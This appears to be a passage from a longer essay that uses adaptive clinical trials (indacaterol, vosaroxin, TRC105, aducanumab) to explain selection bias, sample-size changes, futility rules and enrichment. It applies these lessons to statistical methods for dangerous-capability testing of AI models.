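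Novartis still argued for 150 µg in patients with severe disease, relying partly on a statistical model. FDA analysts applied the same model to a subset of the data and compared its predictions with the patients' actual results. *Limitations of model based dose selection for indacaterol* (2012) reports that those results did not support the claimed benefit. In March 2011 the FDA's advisory committee voted 13 to 4 for approving 75 µg (Novartis, 2011) and 12 to 5 against 150 µg. That July the FDA approved indacaterol at 75 µg only. In two 12-week trials, with 323 and 318 patients, that dose had raised trough FEV1 by 120 and 140 mL more than placebo.

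Some critics thought even 75 µg was too high. *Letter to FDA on Indacaterol Maleate (Arcapta Neohaler)*, from the American consumer group Public Citizen, quotes the FDA's own statistical reviewer, who wrote that 37.5, 75 and 150 µg appeared to have "worked equally well" by the second week of the COPD trial. The FDA relied mainly on the asthma trial, reasoning that people with asthma respond most to such drugs and are most likely to show a difference between doses. In that trial, 75 µg looked better than 37.5 µg, especially after the first dose, but by day 15 the confidence intervals for the two doses overlapped widely. The 75 µg dose was a reasonable choice, but the trials did not establish that it was the lowest dose that would work well enough.

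### What the rule could not find out

INHANCE's lowest dose was 75 µg, so the trial could not have shown whether a smaller dose was enough, whichever doses the committee chose. Under the rule, the committee had to find a dose that did at least as well as the best established drug, both early and late in the day, whereas the FDA wanted the lowest dose that gave most of the benefit. A committee can follow such a rule perfectly and still pick a dose that a regulator will not accept.

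INHANCE illustrates a warning in the ICH draft, published 14 years after the FDA's decision, that an adaptive design "should generally not serve as a replacement for a proper dose-ranging trial". After the trial, the FDA made Novartis test lower doses, which delayed approval until nearly two years after the agency's refusal.

AWARD-5, Eli Lilly's trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, tested seven doses in its first stage and used a scoring rule that combined each dose's effects on blood sugar, weight, heart rate and blood pressure. A dose that lowered blood sugar well could lose points for raising the heart rate, a trade-off that INHANCE had left to the committee's judgement. The rule led to the choice of 0.75 and 1.5 mg, both of which the FDA later approved. Testing seven doses shows more of the dose-response curve than testing INHANCE's four, and the score made the balance of benefit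 and harm explicit. But the designers still had to choose the weights, and different weights could have favoured a different dose.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Statisticians call the exaggeration in a winner's score selection bias. Suppose a tester has five scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 30%, and runs each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. On average, the highest of five independent scores is about 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, or 5.3 points in this case. The winner will therefore score about 35% on average, although it is no better than the rest. In about 59% of such comparisons, at least one scaffold will score 35% or more.

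With 400 tasks per scaffold, the standard error halves and the winner's average excess falls to about 2.7 points. The excess also shrinks if all five scaffolds attempt the same tasks, because an easy batch lifts all their scores together and they differ less by chance. It nearly disappears when one scaffold is far ahead, since a scaffold that truly solved 50% of tasks, against 30% for the others, would almost always win whether or not its score was lucky. The bias is worst when the candidates are about equally good, as the doses in INHANCE seem to have been.

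ICH points out that the selected treatment's effect will still look too large if investigators choose it on an early measure that merely predicts the main outcome. In INHANCE, the 300 µg dose had the best interim trough result, 210 mL, but its advantage had fallen to 180 mL by week 12. The 150 µg dose stayed at 180 mL. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but the drop was small and the measurements were ten weeks apart, so it proves little. The selection rule probably limited the bias by starting from the lowest qualifying dose instead of the highest-scoring one.

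The same bias affected the bars. The early bar was the higher of two measured results, one for formoterol and one for tiotropium, and the higher of two noisy numbers tends to overstate the better drug's true effect. On average this raised the bar slightly, making it harder for a low dose to qualify. Nobody can tell whether this kept 75 µg from qualifying, but the designers could have calculated the bias beforehand.

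### Closed testing and fresh data

Picking the best-looking dose also increases the risk of declaring a useless drug effective. If a company tests the best-looking of four useless doses at the usual 2.5% type I error rate, the real risk is about 9.6% (1 − 0.975⁴) when the results are independent. The risk is somewhat lower when the doses share a placebo group, but still well above 2.5%.

Closed testing is a standard way to bring the risk back down. To claim that a dose works, the company must reject the null hypothesis for that dose and every joint null hypothesis that includes it. For the 150 µg dose, these include "neither 150 nor 300 µg works" and "none of the four doses works". With four doses, each claim requires eight rejections, and each test has a 2.5% risk of a false positive.

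Requiring all eight rejections limits the company's risk of making a false claim. Suppose 75 and 150 µg are useless and the two higher doses work. The company can wrongly claim success for either useless dose only if it also rejects the hypothesis that neither 75 nor 150 µg works. That hypothesis is true, so the company will reject it at most 2.5% of the time. The same argument holds for any other mix of useful and useless doses.

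The joint tests also correct for the number of candidates. A simple version uses the p-value, the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Analysts take the smallest p-value in the group and multiply it by the number of doses. If the best of four doses has a p-value of 0.01 at the interim analysis, the joint p-value is 0.04. Analysts still multiply by four after the committee has dropped two doses, because the committee had four to choose from. They then combine the first-stage and second-stage results, using weights fixed in advance.

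This is simplest when the second stage consists only of new patients, but in INHANCE some patients belonged to both stages. One cautious solution is to analyse the trial as if all four doses had continued to the end and test each remaining dose at a quarter of 2.5%. That keeps the total risk within 2.5%, provided the interim results do not also change the sizes of the remaining groups.

Closed testing limits false claims but does not correct the estimate of how well the winner works. Fresh data can correct it. If the tester runs the winning scaffold on 100 new tasks, its expected score is 30%, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over. Pooling the old and new tasks would give about 33% on average, which leaves half the bias. Using only the new tasks removes the bias but discards half the observations, so the chance error is larger. Drug companies are reluctant to discard data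 because patients are scarce and expensive, so statisticians have developed adjusted estimates that use both stages.

A capability tester can usually use the simpler solution of choosing among scaffolds on development tasks and measuring the chosen one on held-out tasks. The held-out score needs no correction for the number of scaffolds tried, as long as the tester chooses before seeing any held-out results and reports the first full run. The five-scaffold calculation understates the importance of this separation, because testers also rewrite scaffolds to fix failures on the development tasks, and some of those fixes will not help on other tasks. In a dangerous-capability test, an inflated development score would err on the side of caution, but it would still be the wrong number to compare with a threshold. The held-out tasks need to match the kind and difficulty of task for which the threshold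 was set, since an easier or harder set would introduce a new error. Held-out tasks also cannot make up for a narrow search, just as INHANCE's second stage could not make up for the missing doses below 75 µg.

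## Enlarging a trial midway: the vosaroxin trial

INHANCE's committee decided which doses to continue, while the committee for VALOR, a trial of the leukaemia drug vosaroxin, could make the trial bigger. Sunesis, the small Californian company that owned the drug, did not know how much it would lengthen patients' lives, and a trial big enough to detect a modest benefit would have cost far more than one designed to detect a large benefit. Sunesis therefore planned the smaller trial and let the committee enlarge it once, after an interim analysis. The committee enlarged it, but the trial still narrowly missed its target.

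### A trial that could grow once

The patients had acute myeloid leukaemia that had come back or had not responded to treatment. All of them received cytarabine, an older chemotherapy drug. Half also received vosaroxin, and the other half received a placebo. The original plan called for 450 patients and 375 deaths (Ravandi, Ritchie and colleagues, 2015, *Vosaroxin plus cytarabine versus placebo plus cytarabine*). The statistical power of a survival trial depends on the number of deaths rather than the number of patients. With 375 deaths, the trial had a 90% chance of detecting an increase in median survival from five months to seven. That increase corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.71, meaning that at any given time patients on the drug die at 71% of the rate of patients on placebo.

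The interim decision relied on conditional power, the chance that a trial will end with a significant result given the data so far. To calculate it, statisticians must make an assumption about the remaining patients, usually that the drug will work as well for them as it has so far. Mehta and Pocock (2011), in *Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising*, built a design around a middle range of interim results, the "promising zone". These results are too weak to give the trial a comfortable chance of success but strong enough to justify adding patients.

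Mehta works for Cytel, a statistical software and consulting company, whose account of VALOR gives the adaptation rule in outline. Combined with the options that Ravandi and colleagues list, it comes to this:

| Interim result | Planned action |
|---|---|
| Overwhelming evidence of benefit | Stop early for success |
| Promising | Raise the target by half, to 562 deaths and 675 patients |
| Low conditional power | Stop for futility |
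| Anything else | Continue to 375 deaths |

According to Cytel, the interim analysis was planned for after 187 deaths, half of the original target. It took place after 173 deaths. In September 2012 the committee recommended the increase, and Sunesis (2012) announced that it would recruit 225 more patients. *Study of Vosaroxin or Placebo in Combination With Cytarabine*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, states that Sunesis remained blinded and took no part in the interim analysis or its interpretation.

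Anyone who knew the rule could still tell from the enlargement that the drug's interim effect was neither excellent nor hopeless, but nobody could work out the exact effect, because the plan allowed only one larger size. According to Xconomy's *Sunesis Waits Out Suspenseful Final Year of Pivotal Leukemia Trial* (2013), the "promising" result triggered a $25 million payment to Sunesis from Royalty Pharma, an investment firm, while Wall Street traders took the enlargement as a bad sign. Sunesis's chief executive replied that the pessimists did not understand the design.

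### Why an ordinary analysis fails

If investigators test a useless drug at the conventional two-sided 5% level halfway through a trial and again at the end, they have about an 8% chance of at least one significant result. With five equally spaced tests, the chance is about 14%. If they kept recruiting and testing indefinitely, they would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

Resizing a trial can cause false positives even if the investigators test only once, at the end. Statisticians usually summarise each stage with a Z score, the drug's observed advantage divided by its standard error. If the drug is useless, Z exceeds 1.96 only 2.5% of the time. An ordinary analysis pools the stages according to their sizes:

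Z = (√n₁·Z₁ + √n₂·Z₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations in the two stages. A sponsor that chooses n₂ after seeing Z₁ also chooses how much weight the first stage gets. It can reduce the weight of an unlucky first stage by making the second stage very large, or preserve the weight of a lucky one by keeping the second stage small.

Suppose the two stages were planned to be equal in size and Z₁ is only 0.5. To succeed, the sponsor needs a Z₂ of at least 2.27, which a useless drug reaches 1.2% of the time. If the sponsor doubles the second stage, a Z₂ of 2.05 is enough, and a useless drug's chance of success rises to 2.0%. A sponsor that could make the second stage any size, and always chose the most favourable one, would raise its overall false positive rate from 2.5% to about 6.2%, consistent with ICH's warning that the rate can more than double.

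The problem comes from using the drug's apparent effect to decide whether to enlarge the trial. The CARISA investigators avoided it by enlarging their trial without knowing who had received the drug. ICH accepts that an ordinary final analysis is sometimes adequate after such a change.

### Fixing the weights

Statisticians can let the committee choose the size of the second stage if they fix in advance how much each stage will count. The result is a weighted combination test:

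Z = w₁·Z₁ + w₂·Z₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1

Suppose again that the drug is useless. Z₁ then follows the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Whatever size the committee chooses for the second stage after seeing Z₁, Z₂ also follows the standard normal distribution, because the analysts calculate it from new data alone and divide by the standard error for that size. Since this is true for every value of Z₁, the two scores are independent. Their weighted sum is therefore normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of w₁² + w₂², which is 1. It exceeds 1.96 2.5% of the time, as in a trial that never changed size. If the analysts instead set the weights afterwards to match the actual sizes, the weights would depend on Z₁ and this argument would fail.

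In a numerical example with equal weights, each weight is 1/√2, or about 0.707, and the interim result is Z₁ = 1.2. For the combined score to exceed 1.96, Z₂ must be at least 1.57. If the drug keeps working as well as it has so far, the expected Z₂ is 1.2 at the planned size, which gives a conditional power of about 35%. Doubling the second stage raises the expected Z₂ to 1.70 and the conditional power to about 55%. The committee doubles it, and Z₂ turns out to be 1.9. The combined score is 0.707 × 1.2 + 0.707 × 1.9 = 2.19, so the trial succeeds, although neither stage would have been significant alone.

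VALOR's numbers were almost the same. The original plan had 375 deaths, 187 in the first stage and 188 in the second, and the enlargement doubled the second stage to 375. The analysts used the original total to set the first weight at √(187/375), so both weights were close to 0.71. The disadvantage is that each death after the interim analysis counted only about 71% as much as a death before it, because the second stage had twice its planned deaths but no more weight.

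Because the stages of a survival trial overlap, the guarantee also requires the committee to choose the trial's size based on survival alone, not on early signs such as remission rates.

### A near miss

Sunesis had enrolled 711 patients by September 2013. Median survival was 7.5 months with vosaroxin and 6.1 months without it. The hazard ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.02), and the p-value in the primary analysis was 0.061, just above the 0.05 significance threshold.

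The protocol also included a supportive analysis that compared patients within groups of similar age, disease status and location. This removes some of the noise, and the p-value was 0.024. If Sunesis had named it as the primary analysis, VALOR would probably have counted as a success. In their accepted manuscript, Ravandi and colleagues concluded that vosaroxin prolonged survival. In the published conclusion, which The ASCO Post quotes, they were more careful, acknowledging that the primary endpoint showed no significant difference and suggesting that the drug "might be of clinical benefit to some patients".

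The weighting may have made the result look slightly stronger. The hazard ratio and its confidence interval imply a p-value of about 0.10 when every death counts equally, compared with 0.061 in the weighted test. The two calculations differ in other ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that vosaroxin looked better before the interim analysis than after it. Selection bias would produce that pattern, because the trial grew only if the early results were reasonably good.

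The FDA did not accept the supportive analysis as a substitute for the primary one. In July 2015 the agency told Sunesis that it did not support an application without further clinical evidence (BioCentury, *FDA discourages Sunesis from submitting NDA*, 2015). Sunesis said this was because the protocol's primary analysis had not reached statistical significance.

The company then applied in Europe, but only for patients aged 60 and over. In that group, median survival was 7.1 months with vosaroxin and 5.0 months without (p = 0.003), whereas younger patients showed no benefit. EMA's *Qinprezo*, named after the drug's intended brand, explains that the European reviewers had only one main study and did not find its evidence of benefit compelling. They also saw no survival benefit in older patients whose cancer had come back late, and they worried about infections. Sunesis withdrew the application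 in May 2017. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that regulatory experts and the rapporteurs (the European committee members who lead the assessment of an application) had concluded that a majority vote was unlikely for a claim based on "a subgroup of a single pivotal trial".

The regulators were right to hold Sunesis to its primary analysis, even though the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, because a sponsor that can choose between two analyses after seeing both has two chances of success. VALOR's combination test accounted for the choice of sample size, but not for the choice of analysis.

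### Was the promising zone a good idea?

The case for enlarging a trial in the promising zone is partly financial. Mehta and Pocock conclude that the real benefit comes from investing in a trial in stages, and Sunesis received its $25 million only after the interim result. If vosaroxin's true hazard ratio had been 0.77, enlarging the trial from 375 deaths to 562 would also have raised its chance of success from about 72% to about 87%.

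Enlarging the trial would not have been enough if the drug was much weaker than hoped. With a true hazard ratio of 0.87, the figure VALOR observed, even 562 deaths gave only about a 38% chance of a significant result. Sunesis would have needed roughly 2,200 deaths for a 90% chance. ICH also points out that a weaker effect can be significant in an enlarged trial. By an ordinary test, VALOR would have needed an observed hazard ratio of about 0.82 for significance with 375 deaths, but only 0.85 with 562. The sponsor has to decide beforehand whether the smaller benefit would be worthwhile.

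Jennison and Turnbull, in *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials*, found potential pitfalls in Mehta and Pocock's method. The method draws on an earlier result that an ordinary final test doesn't inflate the false positive rate if investigators enlarge the trial only when the interim result is good enough. In a trial with two equal stages, "good enough" means a conditional power of at least 50%, or an interim z-statistic (Z₁) of at least about 1.39. Above that level, adding patients reduces the influence of early luck and makes a false positive less likely.

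But enlarging a trial is not necessarily most useful at the interim results where it is safe under an ordinary test. Suppose the true hazard ratio is 0.77 and the committee can double the second stage, as VALOR's did. If Z₁ is 1.39, doubling raises the chance of success by about 22 percentage points. If Z₁ is 0.6, it raises the chance by about 29 points, but the conditional power appears to be only 6%, so a promising-zone rule would usually not enlarge the trial. With a combination test, enlarging it there would also be safe. Jennison and Turnbull compared the promising-zone method with other designs, including one that chose the zone and the size of the increase by weighing the gain in conditional power against the number of patients added.

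Mehta and two colleagues responded with a reworked design in 2018. Cytel's *Publication Reveals New Promise for Promising Zone Designs* summarises the principle: a sponsor should pay for more patients only if they guarantee a minimum conditional power. The sponsor then knows what it is getting for its money, which suits a small company that has to justify each payment to investors. The design does not fully answer the criticism, because a disappointing interim result can be bad luck as well as a sign of a bad drug. The right zone depends on how plausible a worthwhile effect was before the trial began, which cannot be determined from interim data alone. Cytel sells help with such designs, so it has a commercial interest in how they are judged.

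### More runs, or more effort on each run

A capability tester might also want more data when a model's score falls close to a threshold. Running the model on more tasks with the same scaffold, number of attempts and token budget is like recruiting more patients, because it makes the estimate more precise without changing the quantity being estimated.

Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. Suppose a model solves half the tasks of some type 40% of the time and never solves the other half, for an overall success rate of 20%. If the tester draws 50 tasks at random and runs each once, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. Running each task ten times reduces it to 3.2, but even unlimited runs would leave it at 2.8, because those 50 tasks may be harder or easier than average for their type.

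Allowing more attempts per task changes the estimand. If the tester runs each task ten times and counts it as solved when any attempt succeeds, this model's rate rises from 20% to almost 50%. Another model with a 20% chance on every task would reach 89%. Both models have the same single-attempt rate, so the tester can't convert one measure into the other without knowing how success varies between tasks. The ten-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker could easily retry and see at once which attempt had worked.

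A larger token budget has a similar effect. In AISI's example, a model might go from 5% success with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If its score rose by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, as scores did on AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling would add about 5.4 points, and the model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens. All three scores could be accurate, because each is for a different budget. Enlarging VALOR did not make vosaroxin any stronger, so a higher dose would be a closer comparison for a larger token budget.

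Testers who overlook this can wrongly conclude that a model falls below a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate. The testers run 200 tasks with the smaller token budget, and the model solves 10. They then run 200 new tasks with the larger budget, and it solves 60. The pooled score is 70 out of 400, or 17.5%, which is below the threshold, even though the model solved 30% of the tasks with the larger budget. A combination test would not fix this, because it works only if both stages measure the same thing. The testers have to compare only the larger-budget runs with the threshold.

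### Checking after every run

Clinical trials have only a few interim analyses because each one takes weeks of work. An AI model can finish a task every few minutes, and testers will watch the results come in. Anytime-valid methods control the error rate however often the testers look and whenever they stop.

One such method is to bet against the null hypothesis. For a dangerous-capability test, the null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a 20% threshold. The testers start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet that the true rate is 10%. They multiply the stake by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, after each failure and by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, after each success. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the true rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average.

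Someone who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 40. The testers can therefore check the stake after every run and, if it reaches 40, conclude that the model is below the threshold. Their risk of false reassurance is at most 2.5%, no matter how many runs they are willing to do. Stopping before the stake reaches 40 doesn't increase that risk, but then they can't claim that the model is below the threshold.

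This can also save effort. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the sequential test will need about 100 runs on average, while a fixed-size test would need about 137 for a 90% chance of reaching the same conclusion. The sequential test will sometimes need many more runs than its average, so testers must budget for that. They must also draw the tasks in random order. If the hardest tasks came first, the test could end after 32 failures in a row, before the model reached a task it could do.

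The testers also have to reset the stake to 1 whenever they change the setting. If they carry it over from a small token budget to a large one, failures at the small budget could raise it to 40 with little evidence from the large one. The testers would then have good evidence that the model falls short of 20% on at least one budget, but they need to know whether it reaches 20% on the large one.

With a separate stake for each setting, the testers can require every stake to reach 40 before they call the model safe. They do not need to correct for the number of settings. If the model is over the threshold at one of them, they can wrongly call it safe only if the stake for that setting reaches 40, which has at most a 2.5% chance of happening. Testing more settings gives them more chances to detect a dangerous model, whereas testing more doses in INHANCE made it more likely that a useless drug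 would look effective. The 2.5% limit applies only to the settings that the testers try.

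## Narrowing the patient group or stopping midway: the TRC105 and aducanumab trials

VALOR's committee could rescue a weak trial only by recruiting more of the same patients. The committee for TAPPAS, a trial of the cancer drug TRC105, could also limit recruitment to patients with one form of the disease if the drug looked promising in that form but weak overall. Restricting further enrolment to the patients most likely to benefit is called enrichment, and ICH calls the adaptive version population selection.

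Enrichment, which restricts a trial to the patients most likely to benefit, is useful mainly because it reduces the number of events needed to detect an effect. Suppose a drug slows a disease by 45% in half the patients and does nothing for the rest. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for hazard ratios, the average effect is half the effect in the patients who respond, so a trial in all patients would need about four times as many events as a trial in responders alone.

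### Four zones

The TAPPAS trial recruited people with advanced angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessel lining that affects about 2,000 people a year in the United States and Europe. An existing drug, pazopanib, blocks one of the signals that make blood vessels grow, but this raises levels of endoglin, a protein that growing vessels also need. TRC105 is an antibody against endoglin. In a small early study, patients taking both drugs went a median of 7.8 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 3.0 months in the largest series of patients on pazopanib alone.

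The trial's planners singled out patients with cutaneous angiosarcoma, which starts in the skin and makes up about half of cases. Mehta, Liu and Theuer report in *An adaptive population enrichment phase III trial of TRC105 and pazopanib* that, among 12 patients in the early study who had already had chemotherapy, four of the six with cutaneous disease stayed on the new treatment longer than on their previous one, compared with three of the other six. The only two lasting complete remissions were also in cutaneous patients. The biology explained why TRC105 might work against angiosarcoma in general, but the evidence for singling out the cutaneous subgroup came from only a few patients.

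The committee would look at the results after 40 patients had either died or had their cancer grow, or 30 days after the 120th patient enrolled. It would calculate conditional power for all patients and, if that was low, separately for patients with cutaneous tumors.

| Zone | Conditional power | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Above 95% for all patients | Finish with 190 patients |
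| Promising | 30% to 95% for all patients | Enlarge the trial to 340 |
| Enrichment | Below 30% for all, at least 50% for cutaneous patients | Recruit 160 more patients, all cutaneous |
| Unfavourable | Below 30% for all, below 50% for cutaneous patients | Finish with 190 patients |

Enrichment was thus a last resort. The committee would not consider it if the drug looked even moderately promising overall.

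TAPPAS counted events, so its stages would overlap as VALOR's did, and a committee that used early signs such as scans could raise the type I error rate. The designers solved this by splitting the trial into two cohorts. They would follow the first 120 patients to a fixed total of 60 events, and the committee's decision would affect only the second cohort. The committee could then use everything it saw, and the analysts could combine the two cohorts' p-values without raising the type I error rate.

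### What the simulations revealed

Mehta and colleagues simulated the design 10,000 times under several assumptions and compared it with a fixed trial of the same average size. If TRC105 worked equally well in both forms of the disease, with a hazard ratio of 0.55, the adaptive trial succeeded 84% of the time and the fixed trial 92%. The adaptive trial did worse because the option to narrow the patient group required closed testing, which made success harder even when the committee did not use the option. If the drug worked only in cutaneous patients, the adaptive trial succeeded 58% of the time and the fixed trial 40%. Adding the option therefore relied on the two groups differing, and the experience of three or four patients was weak evidence that they did.

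The rule was also not very good at finding the right patients. In the scenario where TRC105 did nothing for non-cutaneous patients, only 27% of simulated trials landed in the enrichment zone. Multiplying each zone's probability by its success rate shows that about 22% of all trials ended with a positive result for cutaneous patients alone, and about 37% with a positive result for the whole population. The second, more common result would have supported giving the drug to everyone, including the half of patients it did not help.

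### What ICH asks of population selection

To prevent that mistake, ICH asks that a trial continuing in the whole population provide adequate information on the benefits and risks for patients outside the targeted group. The plan should also state what effect in those patients would justify a claim about the whole population.

Suppose a plan required an observed hazard ratio below 0.8 in non-cutaneous patients before the company could claim that TRC105 helped all patients. In a trial enlarged to 340 patients, that group might contribute 85 events. A drug that did nothing for them would pass about 15% of the time, and a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.55 would pass about 96% of the time. The check would be useful, but its false-positive rate of 15% is much higher than the 2.5% allowed for the main result.

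ICH's other requirements apply before the trial starts. Sponsors should name every candidate group and the anticipated rule for choosing among them, and support the choice of groups with earlier trial results or biological evidence. If the groups are separated by a continuous measurement, such as the level of a protein in the blood, sponsors should justify the cutoff. They also need a plan for patients already in the trial when the committee drops their group.

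The FDA is more flexible about how much a sponsor must learn about the patients left out. It considers how strong the reason for enrichment is, how toxic the drug is, and whether doctors are likely to prescribe it to those patients anyway. The last of these seems especially important for a disease like angiosarcoma, which has few treatments and for which doctors may try a drug outside its approved use.

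### The interim look

On 12 April 2019, TRACON Pharmaceuticals (2019), TRC105's developer, announced that it had stopped the trial for futility on the committee's recommendation. It did not name the result's zone, but this was almost certainly the unfavourable one. The formal rule for that zone was to continue to 190 patients, but the designers had also given the committee an informal option to stop, which TRACON had mentioned publicly before the interim analysis.

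Jones, Ravi and colleagues reported results for 123 patients in *Efficacy and Safety of TRC105 Plus Pazopanib vs Pazopanib Alone*. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 4.2 months with both drugs and 4.3 months with pazopanib alone. The hazard ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.84). If the remaining patients had done about as well, the trial's chance of success would have been below 1%. Among the 64 patients with cutaneous disease, the hazard ratio was 1.07, so the early sign of a special benefit for this group had disappeared.

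These figures came from independent reviewers who did not know which treatment patients had received. Assessments by the patients' own doctors, who knew the treatment, gave a hazard ratio of 0.72, which was also not statistically significant. The combination also caused more harm, with anaemia in 44% of patients who took it, compared with 9% of those on pazopanib alone.

Stopping was sensible, although the confidence interval just included the hazard ratio of 0.55 that the company had hoped for. Jones and colleagues concluded that the adaptive design had worked well. It saved time and spared patients a useless treatment, but the committee never used the options to enlarge or narrow the trial, so a simpler trial with one futility analysis would probably have ended the same way.

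### Binding and non-binding futility rules

TAPPAS's informal option was an extreme case of a non-binding futility rule, which the committee may overrule. A binding rule allows a less strict threshold for success in the final test.

Suppose a trial has one interim analysis, after half the data are in, and stops if conditional power is below 20%. This means stopping if the interim Z score is below about 0.97. A useless drug sometimes starts badly and then passes the final test by luck, and the rule stops those trials early. If the committee always follows the rule and the final test still requires a Z score of 1.96, the type I error rate falls from 2.5% to about 2.1%.

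Under a binding rule, the sponsor can lower the final requirement to about 1.86, which brings the error rate back up to 2.5%. But if the committee continues the trial despite the rule, a useless drug has about a 3.1% chance of passing. Under a non-binding rule, the requirement stays at 1.96 and the error rate cannot exceed 2.5%, whatever the committee does.

ICH generally recommends non-binding rules because the decision to stop often depends on safety and other outcomes too. The sponsor gives up a slightly easier final test, which seems a small loss in return for letting the committee use its judgement.

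Both kinds of rule can also stop a trial of an effective drug. If the drug works as well as hoped and the trial would otherwise have a 90% chance of success, the 20% rule stops about 9% of trials. Roughly half of those would have succeeded.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's trials of aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, show how much trouble a futility stop can cause. The company began two almost identical trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, in 2015. Each compared a low dose and a high dose with a placebo over 18 months. The main outcome was a score from 0 to 18, based on interviews with the patient and someone who knew them well. Higher scores meant worse memory and daily functioning.

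The trials counted as futile if conditional power was below 20%. In March 2019 the interim analysis met that criterion and Biogen stopped both trials. Six months later, the company announced that the prediction had been wrong. In the larger dataset available by then, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had worsened by 1.35 points on average, compared with 1.74 on placebo, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012), according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. But in ENGAGE the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group, according to *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*.

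*Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that the interim analysis had pooled the data from both trials. Pooling gives a more precise prediction if the drug works about equally well in both trials. If it appears to work in only one, the pooled estimate falls between the two results. For example, an advantage of 0.4 points in one trial and none in the other would look like an advantage of 0.2 points in both.

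The prediction also assumed that later patients would respond like earlier ones, but Biogen had changed the dosing during the trials. In the high-dose groups, people with the ApoE4 gene variant at first received 6 milligrams per kilogram, until an amendment raised this to 10. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE reached full dosing. Some researchers think this explains the different results, though a gap of seven percentage points seems small for that.

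The FDA's reviewers disagreed about the evidence. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023) compares the two sides and mostly favours the clinical reviewers, who found EMERGE's results "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures. The statistical reviewers thought EMERGE might have succeeded because its placebo group declined unusually fast. Patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points in EMERGE and by 1.56 in ENGAGE. If EMERGE's placebo group had worsened by only 1.56 points, the high dose's advantage in that trial would have shrunk from 0.39 to 0.21.

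Dickson and colleagues reply that a fast-declining placebo group should have made the low dose look better too, yet the low dose's advantage was similar in the two trials, at 0.18 and 0.25 points. They also argue that the statistical reviewers misread the testing plan. The reviewers dismissed EMERGE's positive secondary results for the high dose because the low dose had failed on the main outcome, but the protocol allowed the high-dose tests to continue. Dickson and colleagues seem right about the protocol, but neither point explains why the high dose failed in ENGAGE. The FDA's outside advisers voted against treating EMERGE on its own as strong evidence, and several said they could not ignore ENGAGE.

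In June 2021 the FDA nevertheless granted aducanumab accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency judged that clearing them was likely to predict a benefit to patients. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial that the FDA had required, saying its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

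It is therefore still unclear whether the futility decision was wrong. Only 55% of the 3,285 patients completed the original trials, so stopping early left researchers with weaker evidence to settle the question. If Biogen had let both trials finish, ENGAGE might still have contradicted EMERGE, but researchers would have had complete data from both.

### Dropping task families from a capability test

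Testers with a limited budget might want to narrow a capability test in a similar way. Suppose a set of cyber tasks includes several families, such as breaking into websites, analysing compiled programs and moving through a company's network. If a model often gets partway through the website tasks but makes no progress on the compiled programs, the testers might want to spend their remaining effort on fine-tuning and longer runs for the website tasks, where more elicitation seems likely to help.

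ICH's requirements for population selection would carry over fairly easily. Testers would name the task families in advance and state the rule for dropping one. They would need evidence, perhaps from earlier models, that partial progress predicts which families will respond to more effort. Since partial progress is a matter of degree, they would also have to justify a cutoff, such as completing half the intermediate steps on at least one task in ten.

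Testers should apply the rule to each family separately. If fine-tuning greatly improves one family and leaves five unchanged, the average across all six may rise so little that further work looks futile. Testers who stopped on that basis would repeat Biogen's mistake of pooling results.

Testers lose little by narrowing a test if they are trying to show that a model is dangerous. When good performance in any one task family is enough to cross the capability threshold, a high score on fresh website tasks shows that the model has crossed it, whatever the model can do with compiled programs. But if the score is low, narrowing severely limits what testers can conclude.

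Suppose the model solves none of 40 compiled-program tasks at the first elicitation step and the testers drop that family. They can say with 97.5% confidence that its success rate is below about 9%, but only with that scaffold and token budget. They can't say how it would do after fine-tuning, or that its score would be below the threshold under good elicitation. The model may lack the ability, but it's also possible that the scaffold lacks a necessary tool or the runs are too short.

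The testers also can't report a meaningful score for the whole suite. Suppose the suite has four equally large families, and the testers drop two that scored zero. Fine-tuning then raises the success rate in the other two to 40%. Averaging in the old zeros gives 20%, but if the dropped families would have reached 20% with the same effort, the score for the whole suite should be 30%. Like a score pooled across token budgets, the 20% average does not describe the model at either elicitation step.

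One precaution that takes little extra testing is to keep a random sample of tasks from each dropped family and run them at the strongest elicitation step. If the threshold is a 20% success rate, 17 failures out of 17 would be enough to conclude that the family is below it, because a model at the threshold would fail all 17 only about 2.3% of the time. If the model solves any of the 17, the testers should put the family back into the test. But the elicitation has to suit the dropped family. A model fine-tuned only on website tasks may do no better on compiled programs, even if training on compiled programs would have helped it a lot.

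## Experiments on how far scaffolding and fine-tuning raise measured capability

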